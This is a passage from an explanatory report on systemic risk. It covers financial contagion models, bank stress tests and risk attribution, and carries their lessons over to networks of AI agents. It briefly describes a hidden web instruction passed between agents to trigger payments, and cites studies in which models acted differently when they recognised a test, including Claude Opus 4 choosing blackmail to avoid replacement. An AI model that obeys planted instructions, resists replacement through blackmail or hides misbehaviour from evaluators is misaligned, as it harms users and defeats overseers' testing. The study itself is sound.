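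These numbers are far larger than Glasserman and Young's, but they come from a substitute for the real network. The loans between the 22 institutions were confidential, so Battiston and colleagues used the institutions' shareholdings in one another at the end of 2007. They scaled the shareholdings so that each institution could at first survive at least five defaults, then increased the impacts as share prices fell. The pattern of links stayed the same throughout, so the rise from 0.08 to 0.52 came from falling share prices. Battiston and colleagues advise caution because the real network is unknown.

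The rule for passing on distress is also questionable. A bank that has lost 40% of its capital can still pay its debts, so a lender would rarely write off 40% of a loan to it. *Distress propagation in complex networks* (2015) adds a parameter for how strongly lenders react to small losses. When the parameter is zero, lenders react in proportion to the borrower's losses, as in the example. As it rises, they increasingly ignore small losses, and in the limit they react only to default. Much of the disagreement over the size of contagion is about how lenders react to losses short of default. Visentin and colleagues conclude that the clearing model gives the lowest level of contagion because it assumes no uncertainty about the network or the value of outside assets.

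Whether distress grows or fades depends on how much banks have lent each other relative to their capital. Suppose two banks have each lent the other an amount equal to half their capital. If one loses 10% of its capital, the other loses 5%, then the first loses another 2.5%, and the losses fade. If each loan equals 1.2 times the lender's capital, the losses go from 10% to 12% to 14.4% and keep growing until a bank fails. In a larger network, the equivalent of this ratio is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of loan-to-capital ratios, and shocks fade if it is below 1. *Understanding Financial Contagion* (2025) describes this eigenvalue as a version of leverage for a whole network. *DebtRank* (2015), a follow-up to Battiston and colleagues' work, found that this amplification fell steadily from 2008 to 2013. In 2008, small shocks were enough to put every bank in its model into serious distress.

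### When more links help and when they hurt

Gai and Kapadia separate the chance of a cascade from how far it spreads. They simulated 1,000 identical banks, each with assets of 100, of which 20 were loans to other banks, and capital of 4. Each bank divided its loans equally among its borrowers, and recovered nothing from a borrower that failed. A bank with four borrowers loses 5 if one fails, so it fails too. A bank with eight borrowers loses 2.5 if one fails and survives, but it fails if a second borrower does.

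Gai and Kapadia then generated 1,000 random networks for each average number of borrowers and made one bank fail in each network. When banks had an average of three or four borrowers, about 80% of these failures set off a cascade that brought down more than 5% of the banks. For any average above eight, at most five of the 1,000 failures set off a cascade, but each cascade brought down every bank in the network. A network can therefore survive hundreds of failures and still be at risk of total collapse.

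Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2015), in *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks*, proved a related result about the size of the shock. Dense links are best when the shock is smaller than all the banks' spare funds combined, and among the worst when it is larger. Consider ten banks that each owe the other banks a total of 100, and that are owed the same amount. Each has 5 to spare after paying depositors and other outside creditors, who come first. One bank then suffers a loss. The number of banks that fail depends on how they have arranged their loans:

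| Initial loss | Every bank lends equally to all the others | Each bank lends to one other, in a ring | Two separate groups of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| 60 | 10 | 10 | 5 |

If the first bank loses 38, it absorbs 5 and passes on 33. Divided among nine lenders, that is less than 4 each, so they all survive. In a ring, a single lender takes the whole 33. It absorbs 5, fails and passes on 28, and five more banks fail before the loss runs out. If the first bank loses 60, it passes on 55, or about 6 to each of nine lenders, and all of them fail. Separating the banks into two groups protects five of them because the depositors and other outside creditors of the failed banks take the rest of the loss.

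Acemoglu and colleagues stress that these results depend on the links being debts. A debt is worth its full amount until the borrower gets into trouble, and then it loses value, so good and bad news don't cancel out. In their earlier work on networks whose members pass on effects in proportion to their size, a ring was as stable as any other arrangement in which all members had equally strong links.

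### Forced sales and overlapping portfolios

Forced sales can spread losses even between banks that have not lent to each other. Gai and Kapadia added them to their model by assuming that the price of outside assets falls by 10% when failed banks have sold a tenth of the system's total. If 5% of the banks fail and sell all their outside assets, the price then falls by about 5%. Each surviving bank has outside assets of 80, so it loses about 4, which is all of its capital.

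In Gai and Kapadia's simulations, forced sales made cascades larger and allowed them to occur in more kinds of networks. The main results didn't change much, partly because most cascades were already very large without forced sales. The model probably understates the effect, since its banks sell only after they fail, whereas real banks often sell to avoid failing. *Network models of financial systemic risk* reports that links between banks can greatly increase losses when combined with forced sales and overlapping portfolios, though defaults alone rarely do.

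To study overlapping portfolios, economists use a different kind of network, which links institutions to the things they own or insure. Kley, Klüppelberg and Reinert (2017), in *Conditional risk measures in a bipartite market structure*, multiply the loss on each object by an institution's share of it, then add these up to get the institution's total loss. From this they derive versions of CoVaR and expected shortfall without using share prices. The network also combines the two main alternatives to contagion in one calculation, since it shows both which institutions share an exposure and how large their shares are.

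### Filling in missing links

Researchers often know how much each bank has lent and borrowed in total, but not which banks it lent to or borrowed from. *Reconstruction methods for networks* (2018) reviews methods for estimating these missing links. A common approach is to spread each bank's lending across the other banks as evenly as the known totals allow.

In all three arrangements in the table of ten banks, every bank lends 100 and borrows 100, so a researcher who had only the totals could not tell them apart. If the researcher assumed that loans were spread evenly, as in the first column, they would predict one failure after a loss of 38, but there would be seven if the network was a ring. After a loss of 60, they would predict ten failures, but there would be five if the banks were in two separate groups. Because the prediction can be too low or too high, a safety margin in one direction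 would not correct it. A better approach is to run the model on many networks that fit the same totals and report the full range of results. Glasserman and Young's limit avoids the problem because it holds for any arrangement of links, but it can't identify which banks would fail.

### How links between agents differ from debts

A debt has a fixed size, so B can lose at most the 100 that A owes it. B's capital also absorbs part of the loss before it reaches C. If A has several lenders, they share a single shortfall.

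None of this is true of a message between AI agents. Suppose Agent A reads a web page that contains a hidden instruction and forwards it to Agent B, which can make payments. A has lost nothing, but B might pay out $1 million. A could also send the instruction to fifty agents, and each would receive all of it rather than a fiftieth. Other kinds of links differ from debts in their own ways:

| Link | What can pass along it | What limits the harm | What can stop it |
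|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | A missed payment | The amount of the debt | The lender's capital |
| Message | A false statement or harmful instruction | What the receiving agent can do | A check before the agent acts |
| Permission | Control of an account, file or tool | The scope of the permission | Human approval, or withdrawing the permission |
| Shared memory | A false record | What all the agents that read it can do | Checking new entries and deleting bad ones |
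| Delegated task | Missing or faulty work | How much depends on the task | Another agent that can do it |

A permission with a spending limit is the kind most like a debt. If A can spend at most $500 from B's account, A can't cost B more than $500 through that account. But a permission to read medical records puts no dollar limit on the possible loss. Permissions can also multiply. If A can give ten other agents their own $500 allowances, the possible loss rises by $5,000.

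A false record in shared memory can remain after the agent that wrote it has shut down or been repaired, and can mislead another agent that has never exchanged a message with that agent. Isolating the first agent to fail would stop new false records but leave the old ones in place.

Supply chains are the best comparison for delegated tasks. Fialkowski, Havlin and Thurner (2026), in *Catastrophic disruption cascades driven by the nonlinearity of systemic risk*, used 2015 tax records to reconstruct the links between roughly 100,000 firms in Ecuador, then simulated failures. When two of these firms failed in separate simulations, total production fell by a combined 0.36%. When both failed together, it fell by 94%, about 260 times as much, because customers could replace either supplier only while the other was still working.

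Such pairs are very rare. In a random sample of two million pairs, only 0.14% caused more than four times the sum of their separate losses. Fialkowski and colleagues found the most dangerous combinations by simulating the failure of 100 or 500 firms at once and then narrowing each group down to the few firms responsible. An operator of agents could search the same way for sets of backups that can tolerate one failure but not two. DebtRank would miss these combinations because it never estimates a joint loss larger than the sum of the separate losses.

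### Which parts of the models still work

The clearing model's repayment rules apply to agents only where the links are payments or limited budgets. The idea of a fixed point is more widely useful, since one agent's condition can depend on another's, which depends in turn on the first's. But there may no longer be a single solution. If two agents each treat the other's records as confirmation of their own, it is consistent for both to be right or for both to be wrong. Even for banks, Glasserman and Young guarantee a single solution only if bankruptcy costs aren't too high. With a β of 0.43, the guarantee ends when each dollar of shortfall destroys a further $1.32.

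Glasserman and Young's limit of 1.75% has no equivalent for agents, because it requires every bank to pass on less loss than it receives. Their comparison between linked and unlinked networks can still be applied to agents. An operator could introduce the same faults into two test copies of a network, one with its usual links and one in which each agent receives recorded, correct messages instead of live ones. The recorded messages would serve the same purpose as the safe assets that replaced loans between banks. The difference in harm between the two copies would be the harm that the links add.

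DebtRank's treatment of partial distress suits agents whose work gets worse without stopping. An operator would have to measure one agent's impact on another, for example by raising Agent A's error rate by ten percentage points and recording how much Agent B's rises, because it can't calculate that impact by dividing a loan by capital. The operator would also have to drop the rule that each member passes on distress only once, since a faulty agent can keep sending bad messages.

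Whether Gai and Kapadia's model applies to a network of agents depends on how the agents decide what to trust. Gai and Kapadia note two differences between their model and most models of disease. In their model, a bank becomes more vulnerable to one borrower's failure if another has already failed, and having more borrowers can protect a bank by spreading its risk. An agent that acts only when three of five sources agree is similar, because one bad source can't mislead it and extra sources may help. An agent that obeys any single instruction is more like a person exposed to a disease, because each new link is another possible source of infection. The five sources protect the agent only if they fail independently, and they may not if they all run on the same foundation model.

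In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, dense links help by dividing a loss among many institutions. Links between AI agents can divide work in the same way. If one of ten agents stops while handling 38 invoices an hour, and each of the others can take on five more, they can absorb the work because they have room for 45. If the agent was handling 60, they would all be overloaded. A harmful instruction doesn't get smaller when more agents share it, so dense links don't protect against it. Separating the agents into groups can contain both overloads and harmful instructions, but it also prevents one group from helping another.

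Kley and colleagues' map of institutions and shared objects needs the least change to fit AI agents. An operator could put agents on one side and their foundation models, tools, data sources and login systems on the other. In one of their examples, insurers divide each claim equally, whereas every agent that relies on a shared model can suffer the whole of a fault in it. The weights on the map would therefore have to describe how badly a fault would affect each agent, rather than the agent's share of a fixed loss.

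### What a map of agent links would have to record

A map of an agent network would need to record each link's direction and type, what the sender can cause the receiver to do, and any limits on that. It would also need to show whether the receiver can pass the same content on, how long the content lasts, and how often the receiver's checks catch deliberately planted errors. For each agent, the map would need to list the shared systems it relies on, the other agents that could replace it, and its version, because an update can change how an agent responds to the same message.

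Gai and Kapadia keep their network fixed during a cascade because failures spread too quickly for banks to change their lending. Agents may be able to find new partners or start new agents while a failure is spreading. A map of an agent network therefore has to include the links agents are allowed to make, as well as those they have already used.

Missing links would be harder to estimate between agents than between banks. A bank's total lending limits how much it can lose on its loans, but the number of messages an agent receives doesn't limit the harm they can do. One message that authorises a large payment may matter more than a million routine ones. An operator that sees only its own agents would also be unable to see what is at the other end of any link to another company.

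Such a map could help estimate aggregate capability, because it would show which tools, data and skills the agents can combine. The contagion models can't make that estimate, since they calculate only how failures spread. If a link between two agents never carried a fault, it would not affect the models' results, even if it let the agents do something dangerous that neither could do alone.

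## Stress tests: asking what a severe scenario would do

Market measures depend on past prices, and network models depend on an assumed rule for how losses spread. A stress test estimates how institutions would fare in a chosen severe scenario, such as a deep recession. Supervisors can use it to study an event that has never happened, and can ask the institutions how they would react. They don't need to know how likely the scenario is, so the test doesn't give a probability of failure.

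### The American test of 2009

The examination of the 19 largest US banks, which Acharya and colleagues used to check marginal expected shortfall, began in February 2009. Bernanke (2009), in *Statement regarding the Supervisory Capital Assessment Program*, said that these banks held two-thirds of the banking system's assets, and that more than 150 examiners, economists, accountants and other specialists worked on the test. The Federal Reserve's *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009) describes what they did:

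1. **Scenario.** Supervisors wrote two paths for the economy in 2009 and 2010. The baseline followed the consensus forecast, and the "more adverse" path was a deeper and longer recession.
2. **Projected losses.** Each bank estimated its own losses. Supervisors supplied a range for each kind of loan, such as 3–4% for prime mortgages and 21–28% for subprime ones in the adverse scenario, and a bank could depart from the range if it had evidence. Supervisors then checked the estimates against their own benchmarks and set the final figures. The total was about $600 billion. Losses on loans came to 9.1% over two years, more than in the worst years of the 1930s.
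3. **Resulting capital.** Supervisors subtracted the losses from each bank's capital and expected earnings. To pass, a bank had to end 2010 with common equity above 4% of its risk-weighted assets, and with a broader measure of capital above 6%. Ten banks fell short, by a total of $185 billion. Nearly all of them had enough capital on the broader measure but too little common equity, which absorbs losses first.
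4. **Disclosure.** Supervisors published the results for each bank by name. They normally keep such findings confidential, but they hoped to reduce uncertainty about which banks were sound.
5. **Required action.** Asset sales, changes to existing capital and better earnings had already covered $110 billion of the shortfall by May. The ten banks had a month to plan how to raise the remaining $75 billion and six months to do it.

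The US Treasury offered capital to banks that could not raise enough from investors. Without that offer, announcing that a bank was billions of dollars short might have started a run on it. Nine of the ten banks raised the money without further help from the Treasury. The exception was GMAC, a car-loan company. The test is widely regarded as a success, but it is hard to separate the effect of publishing the results from the effect of the government's backing. The adverse scenario was also milder than it looked at the time. It assumed that unemployment would average 8.9% in 2009, but it actually averaged 9.3%.

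### Tests in 2025 and 2026

The Federal Reserve now tests large banks every year and uses the results to set how much extra capital each must hold. The *2026 June Dodd-Frank Act Stress Test* (2026) projects that the 32 banks tested would lose nearly $708 billion in the severe scenario. Their combined capital ratio would fall from 12.8% to 11.2%, well above the 4.5% minimum.

| | 2025 test | 2026 test |
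|---|---|---|
| Number of banks | 22 | 32 |
| Peak unemployment | 10% | 10% |
| Fall in house prices | 33% | 30% |
| Fall in commercial property prices | 30% | 39% |
| Fall in share prices | 50% | 58% |
| Three-month Treasury rate | falls to 0.1% | falls to 0.1% |
| Ten-year Treasury rate | falls to 1.0% | falls to 2.3% |
| Fall in banks' capital ratio | 1.8 points | 1.6 points |

These results are poor evidence that banks became safer between the two years. The Federal Reserve's models project higher earnings in a recession for banks with strong recent interest income, so strong interest income in 2025 improved the 2026 result. Regreport.info's *Fed's 2025 stress test shows banks well positioned to withstand severe recession* (2025) attributed the small fall in 2025 partly to unintended volatility in the models. In February 2026, the Federal Reserve decided to leave the banks' extra capital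 requirements unchanged until 2027, when it could recalculate them with revised models.

Hałaj, a stress-test specialist at the European Central Bank (ECB), explains in the lecture *Systemic Risk in Finance* that Europe runs an EU-wide test of bank capital every second year and tests particular topics, such as cyberattacks or climate, in the years between. Under the scenario in the 2025 EU-wide test, 64 banks would have lost €547 billion, and their capital ratio would have fallen by 3.7 percentage points to about 12%. The ECB chose geopolitical risk as the topic for 2026.

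### Top-down, bottom-up and reverse tests

In a bottom-up test, each bank calculates its own losses from the scenario. In a top-down test, the supervisor calculates every bank's losses with its own models. Banks know their loans better, but they have a reason to report small losses. A supervisor applies the same model to every bank, but that model may leave out what is unusual about one of them. The 2009 test combined the two approaches, since supervisors checked the banks' estimates against their own. The Bank of England's *Stress testing the UK banking system* (2024) describes a purely top-down exercise, in which banks submitted no projections.

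A reverse stress test begins with failure and looks for events that would cause it. Suppose a bank has $6 billion of capital to spare, and loses $3 billion for every 10% fall in house prices and $1 billion for every one-point rise in interest rates. A 20% fall in house prices would use up the spare capital. So would a six-point rise in rates, or a 10% fall in prices combined with a three-point rise in rates, although neither change in that combination might look alarming alone. The bank can then ask which of these scenarios is most plausible.

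The ECB designed its 2026 test this way. It asked 110 banks to identify the geopolitical events that would reduce their capital ratios by at least three percentage points. Each bank could therefore describe a different scenario, which helps find weaknesses that a single recession scenario would miss but makes the banks harder to compare. The search for dangerous combinations of failing firms in Ecuador, described above, was a kind of reverse test for a whole network.

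### Letting firms react to one another

Most stress tests cover one sector at a time and assume that each bank keeps the same kinds of assets and debts throughout. Hałaj lists both as gaps, because banks would respond to a crisis and their responses would affect others. The Bank of England tried to fill these gaps with its system-wide exploratory scenario, which it calls the first exercise of its kind in the world (Bank of England, 2024).

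About 50 firms took part, including banks, insurers, pension schemes, hedge funds, asset managers and clearing houses. They accounted for over 60% of trading in British government bonds (gilts). The scenario covered ten business days, in which a geopolitical crisis raised gilt yields by 1.15 percentage points and a mid-sized hedge fund defaulted. The Bank gave firms daily figures for about 40 market prices and indicators.

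In the first round, which began in November 2023, each firm worked out its losses and said what it would do about them. The Bank added up the answers and compared what firms expected of each other. In the second round, in 2024, the Bank told firms where their expectations conflicted, made the scenario worse to reflect their combined actions, and asked what they would do differently.

The answers showed how a shock to government bonds could reach the market for company debt:

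1. Falling bond prices led to demands for £94 billion of extra collateral from firms other than banks. These firms met most of the demands by handing over bonds.
2. Some of the collateral came from funds that pension schemes use to make leveraged investments in gilts. To rebuild their reserves, these funds asked the pension schemes for £16.5 billion.
3. To pay, pension schemes withdrew money from other funds. Corporate bond funds then had to sell about £7 billion of assets, perhaps half of them in sterling.
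4. Other firms were selling sterling corporate bonds too, but banks were willing to hold only about £4 billion of the safer ones, and five banks accounted for 85% of that amount. Prices would therefore have to drop rapidly to attract other buyers.

The exercise also revealed a conflict between the firms' plans. Many firms expected to borrow more from banks against their gilts. The banks had the money to lend more but worried about which clients might default. They would renew existing loans to nearly all participating clients but increase lending to fewer than 20%. As with Bank 2 in Morris and Shin's example, each refusal to lend more was prudent for the bank that made it. Testing one firm at a time could have missed this conflict, because the borrower's plan and the bank's could each have seemed acceptable on its own.

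The gilt market coped, but with little spare capacity. Sales reached 70% of the amount banks were willing to take on before demanding better terms, and another £0.5 billion of long-dated gilts would have reached the limit. If banks had found it much harder to hedge their risks, sales would have reached 130% of what they were willing to take on.

The results depend heavily on when the exercise took place. Firms used their positions on October 31, 2023, when hedge funds as a group were lending cash in the market for loans against gilts, but during 2024 the funds became large borrowers. Large firms were also overrepresented, and firms described what they would do, which may differ from how they would act in a panic. Two rounds can reveal conflicting plans but not where the reactions would end. The exercise is therefore better evidence about how firms affect each other than about how much money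 they would lose. The Bank of England has since begun another such exercise on private markets, according to its *Financial Stability Report* (2025).

### Institutions that passed and then failed

In July 2010 European supervisors tested 91 banks and found only seven short of capital, by a total of €3.5 billion. Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland both passed. Four months later, losses at Irish banks helped force the government to accept an €85 billion rescue programme. The Central Bank of Ireland ran a harsher test, using an outside firm's estimates of loan losses, and in March 2011 it told the same two banks to raise €18.5 billion. The European test had underestimated their losses on property and did not cover the risk that depositors and other lenders would withdraw their money.

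Dexia, a French and Belgian bank, passed the next European test, in July 2011, with a capital ratio of 10.4% in the adverse scenario, more than twice the required 5%. That October, the French, Belgian and Luxembourg governments had to rescue it. Dexia had paid for long-term assets with short-term borrowing, and lenders stopped renewing the loans. The test had examined its capital but not its ability to keep borrowing. Hałaj still sees a gap in testing capital and funding separately, since trouble with either can cause trouble with the other.

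Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac also had more capital than their stress test required in early 2008, months before the government took them over. The test understated losses, according to *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (Frame, Gerardi and Willen, 2015), because the scenario's fall in house prices was too mild and because the regulator never updated the model that predicted mortgage defaults, even as the mortgage market changed.

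Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after customers withdrew $42 billion in a day. The bank had bought long-term bonds when interest rates were low, and their value fell when rates rose. By the end of 2022 it had about $15 billion of unrecognised losses on bonds it planned to hold to maturity, compared with total equity of about $16 billion. It had grown so quickly that it was not due to enter the Federal Reserve's stress test until 2024. Barr (2023), in *Review of the Federal Reserve's Supervision and Regulation of Silicon Valley Bank*, also found that managers changed the assumptions behind the bank's own risk measures when those measures showed too much risk.

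Testing Silicon Valley Bank earlier would probably not have helped, because the Federal Reserve's severe scenarios in those years assumed falling interest rates, which would have made the bank's bonds more valuable. Rates fall in the 2025 and 2026 scenarios too. The Federal Reserve tried some scenarios with rising rates in 2024, but they did not affect capital requirements. To expose the weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank and Dexia, the tests needed a different kind of shock, not a deeper recession in the main scenario.

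### Predictable tests and the case for publishing models

Banks can prepare for a test they can predict. *Are the Federal Reserve's Stress Test Results Predictable?* (Glasserman and Tangirala, 2015) found that banks' projected losses in the 2013 and 2014 tests were almost perfectly correlated. The correlation shows that banks had an opportunity to game the tests, but it does not prove that they did.

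Other researchers have found more direct evidence. Cornett, Minnick and colleagues (2020) found in *An examination of bank behavior around Federal Reserve stress tests* that tested banks raised their capital ratios more than other banks in the quarter that supplied the test's starting figures, and that the increase then reversed. In Europe, where banks run their own models, Niepmann and Stebunovs (2018) compared the 2014 and 2016 tests in *Modeling Your Stress Away*. They found that model changes reduced projected losses most at the banks whose losses would have risen most under the new scenario.

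There are still good reasons to publish a supervisor's models. Outsiders can find mistakes in a published model, and a bank can plan its capital better if it knows how supervisors will calculate the requirement. *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (Leitner and Williams, 2023) adds that secrecy can discourage lending that would benefit the economy, because a bank may not offer a new kind of loan if it doesn't know how the test will treat it. The paper shows that publishing is better under some conditions, even though banks can game a published model.

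On September 30, 2026, the Federal Reserve voted 6–1 to make its stress tests more open by inviting public comment on its scenarios and models every year, and to average each bank's results over two years (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* (Bao Yilong 鲍奕龙, 2026), a report for a Chinese financial news site, adds that the averaging will begin in 2028 and that the Federal Reserve expects the changes to halve the yearly volatility of capital requirements. Banking groups, which had sued for more openness in 2024, welcomed the result. Michael Barr, the only governor to vote against the changes, said they would significantly weaken the tests. Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official, argued that the tests are increasingly hollow and that supervisors should use them to look for weaknesses instead of setting capital requirements.

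Averaging reduces the effect of model errors, but it also delays the response to real problems. If a bank's projected fall in capital rises from two points to four, its requirement will at first reflect only three. Publishing the scenarios in advance is riskier than publishing the models, because a bank that knows both can prepare for one shock instead of many. The experience with Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac suggests that supervisors must also be able to change a published model quickly when it stops working.

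### What a stress test of an agent network would involve

The Bank of England's exercise is the best starting point for a test of AI agents, because it lets the participants react to each other. Imagine five companies whose 60 agents order, deliver and pay for hospital supplies. Forty of the agents run on the same foundation model. The test would need:

- **Participants.** All five companies would take part, together with the provider of the shared model and the people who approve unusual orders. Leaving out the approvers would hide any limit on how much they can check.
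- **A shared environment.** The agents would work in a copy of the real system, with imitation money, accounts, messages and shared memory.
- **A shock.** The model's provider might release a faulty update that makes agents confuse the day and the month in some dates. An order for April 3 (4/3) would then arrive on March 4, or the other way round.
- **Rounds of reaction.** The agents would respond to the fault, and the organiser would feed the combined effects back to them.
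- **A record of harm.** The organiser would count each type of harm separately.

Suppose in the first round each of five companies' agents notice something wrong and send 200 doubtful orders an hour to the same outside reviewers. The reviewers can check 300 an hour, so each company's plan would work on its own, but together the companies send 1,000. In the second round, the organiser limits each company to 60 checks an hour and observes what its agents do with the other 140 orders. The agents might hold these orders, which delays deliveries, or approve them unchecked. The Bank of England found the same kind of conflict between borrowers and banks.

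The results could look like this:

| Type of harm | What to record |
|---|---|
| Financial | Money wrongly paid, and how much the companies got back |
| Privacy | People whose records reached someone without permission to see them |
| Interrupted service | Hospitals without supplies, and for how long |
| Physical safety | Patients whom missing or wrong supplies could injure |
| Lasting errors | False records that remain after the provider repairs the model |

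A bank supervisor can express the result as a capital ratio and compare it with a pass mark. Harm from agents has no common unit, so an agent test would need a separate limit for each type of harm. The organiser should also run the test without the faulty update and subtract any harm that still occurs. Because the same agents may act differently each time, the organiser would have to repeat both versions many times and report the expected shortfall as well as the average harm.

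In the Bank of England's exercise, firms had months to describe what they thought they would do. The organiser of an agent test has the large advantage of being able to run the actual agents, for as many rounds as their reactions take to settle. Researchers have already put AI agents through simulated bank runs. But the organiser would still need all five companies to cooperate. The Bank of England could call on regulators with authority over many of its participants, and most agent networks have no equivalent.

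This design measures danger after a fault. It would reveal little about aggregate capability, since the agents are only trying to do their usual work. To test that, the organiser would have to give them a new task and see whether they could do it together.

### Finding scenarios

The faulty update is an obvious scenario. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, by Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, offers a way to find less obvious ones. They searched earlier research for cases of groups of agents behaving badly, and used an existing classification to look for feedback between individual agents and the system as a whole. They then drew diagrams of who interacts with whom and worked through two imagined settings, an electricity grid and a welfare system. They identified 17 risks in seven categories.

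In the electricity scenario, a favourable forecast leads several trading agents to buy. The price rises slightly, and trend-following agents buy too. News services report the rise, and the first agents treat the reports as another reason to buy. Even if no agent malfunctions, the price loses its connection to the cost of generating power and may then collapse.

The welfare scenario unfolds much more slowly. One agency's agent wrongly labels a person as high-risk, and other agencies' agents accept the label. The person and others like them face more checks and stop applying for help. The system then treats the drop in applications as a drop in need and cuts the budget. A ten-day test would miss this, so the length of a test has to depend on the kind of harm it is meant to detect.

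Darius and colleagues provide scenarios that need more work before they can be run as tests. They don't estimate how likely each risk is or how much harm it would do, and their diagrams can't be run as simulations. To test the electricity scenario, an organiser would have to decide how many agents read the same news, how strongly they react and how much power they can buy. Darius and colleagues also acknowledge that they don't cover every domain. Searching earlier research tends to find risks that somebody has already considered, although working through new settings can add others.

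No method can guarantee that a test includes the scenario that eventually occurs. Testers can depend less on imagination by disabling shared tools, models and data sources, alone and in groups, without specifying why they failed. A login system can fail because of a cyberattack, an unpaid bill or a flood, and the agents that rely on it lose access in every case. This method would work less well for components that keep running but give plausible wrong answers, because they can be wrong in many ways.

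### Agents that recognise a test

Some AI models can tell when researchers are testing them. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models a mixture of transcripts from tests and from real use. They scored how well each model told the two apart, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. Models recognised tests more easily in transcripts of agents at work than in transcripts of ordinary conversations, which is a concern for agent stress tests. Today's leading models are much more capable and may well be better at this too.

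Recognising a test can also change what a model does. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch and colleagues (2025) placed Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company where it could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced, and asked it to consider whether the situation was real. It chose blackmail in 55.1% of the cases where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was being tested. This doesn't prove that recognising the test caused the difference, since the cases may have differed in other ways. Schoen and colleagues (2025) found stronger evidence in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, where awareness of a test caused models to take fewer covert actions and unawareness caused them to take more.

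Banks also know when supervisors are testing them, and some improve their figures for the test. But a bank can't make its borrowers repay their loans because of a test. An AI agent that recognises a test may behave differently, and its behaviour is what the organiser wants to measure. Agents that all run on one model may recognise the test at the same time, and even if they run on different models, one that recognises it could tell the others.

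Organisers can make a test harder to recognise by using real past messages and realistic accounts, and by starting the shock after a long period of ordinary work. They can also compare the agents' behaviour before the shock with their behaviour in real use. A large difference would suggest that the other results are unreliable, but a small one would not prove that the agents had failed to notice the test. Organisers can also suppress the model's internal signs of recognition. The *System Card* for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic, 2025) reported that this made some kinds of misbehaviour more common.

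Whether agents recognize a stress test matters far more when the harm depends on their choices, such as whether to approve an unchecked order or hide a mistake. An agent with a faulty model that misreads dates will probably misread them even if it suspects a test, and 1,000 doubtful orders will still overwhelm reviewers who can check only 300. Stress tests are therefore more reliable for finding shared faults and overloaded backups than for showing that agents will behave well under pressure.

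## Dividing a total among the members that produce it

A stress test can estimate how much harm a whole network would suffer, but a supervisor can only give orders to individual firms. Tarashev, Borio and Tsatsaronis (2009) explain in *The systemic importance of financial institutions* that supervisors have to calibrate their tools for the system as a whole, then apply them to one institution at a time. For that they need an attribution, a division of the total risk among the members that produce it.

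Supervisors use the shares to decide which banks must hold extra capital, so that the banks whose failure would do the most damage are less likely to fail. A charge based on the shares could also make a bank bear costs it now imposes on others. If a bank keeps the profit from a gamble while other banks and taxpayers bear part of the loss, it will gamble more than is good for the economy.

### Three rules and a worked example

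Imagine three AI agents. Agents B and C read incoming invoices and forward them to Agent A, which pays them. An attacker sends fake invoices to both B and C, and nobody checks them. The loss depends on which agents are running:

| Agents running | Loss ($ thousand) |
|---|---|
| Any one alone | 0 |
| A and B | 6 |
| A and C | 6 |
| B and C | 0 |
| A, B and C | 12 |

The simplest rule is to remove one member and see how much the total falls:

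contribution = loss with everyone − loss without that member

Removing A prevents the whole loss of 12, and removing either B or C alone prevents 6. These contributions add up to 24, twice the actual loss, because every fake payment needs one agent to forward the invoice and another to pay it, and the rule counts the full payment against both.

The remove-one rule can also give a total that is too low. If Agents D and E can each leak the same file, removing either one changes nothing because the other still leaks it, so both get a contribution of zero even though the file leaks. The rule also assumes that the remaining agents behave as before, which may be wrong if one of them takes over the removed agent's work.

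The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing the gains from cooperation, avoids both problems. Start with no agents and add them one at a time in a random order, recording how much the loss rises as each one joins. An agent's share is its average rise over all possible orders. With three agents there are six orders, and A's share is:

⅓ × (loss with A alone) + ⅙ × (loss with A and B − loss with B) + ⅙ × (loss with A and C − loss with C) + ⅓ × (loss with all three − loss with B and C)

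= 0 + 1 + 1 + 4 = 6

The Shapley value splits each loss of 6 equally between the two agents that caused it together, so B and C get 3 each, and all the shares add up to 12. D and E would each get half of the harm from the leaked file. If the 12 measured a benefit the agents had produced, the same arithmetic would divide the credit.

Euler allocation, named after the mathematician whose theorem it relies on, asks how quickly the total risk would grow if one member became slightly larger:

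share = member's size × rise in total risk per unit of extra size

*Capital Allocation to Business Units and Sub-Portfolios* (Tasche, 2007) describes how banks can use Euler allocation to divide their capital among business units, for example to find concentrations of risk or to set prices. The shares add up to the total only if doubling every member's size doubles the risk. The three agents don't meet that condition, because the loss quadruples if B and C forward twice as many fake invoices and A pays twice as large a fraction of them. Their Euler shares are 12, 6 and 6, the same as under the remove-one rule.

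For expected shortfall, a member's Euler share is its average loss in the system's worst cases, which is the idea behind marginal expected shortfall. When the two imaginary banks in the first section had lent against the same houses, their joint expected shortfall was $34 million, of which Bank A's share is $12 million and Bank B's is $22 million. When their losses never coincided, the joint figure was $23.8 million, but the division is ambiguous. A $12 million loss at Bank A ties with one at Bank B for fifth place among the worst outcomes, so $2.4 million of the total could be assigned to either bank. A small change in one bank's size would break the tie and assign the whole $2.4 million to one of them.

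The best rule depends on what the shares are for. Suppose A's owner could spend $8,000 on proper checks that would prevent $12,000 of losses. The checks are worth adding, but if a supervisor charged the owner A's Shapley share of $6,000, the owner would save money by paying the charge and leaving A as it is. If the charge were $12,000, the owner would save money by adding them. Charges meant to change behaviour should therefore follow the remove-one rule, even if they add up to more than the total loss. The supervisor would have to recalculate them after each repair, since B and C can do no harm once A checks its invoices. Shapley shares are better when the shares must add up to the total.

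### Applying the Shapley value to banks

*Attributing systemic risk to individual institutions* (Tarashev, Borio and Tsatsaronis, 2010) applies the Shapley value to banks. The method needs only a risk measure, such as value at risk or expected shortfall, that can be computed for every group of banks. Unlike ΔCoVaRs, the banks' shares always add up to the system's total risk. A bank that adds no risk to any group gets a share of zero, and swapping two banks' roles swaps their shares. If a supervisor is unsure which of two risk models is right, it can average the shares from both, giving more weight to the model it trusts more.

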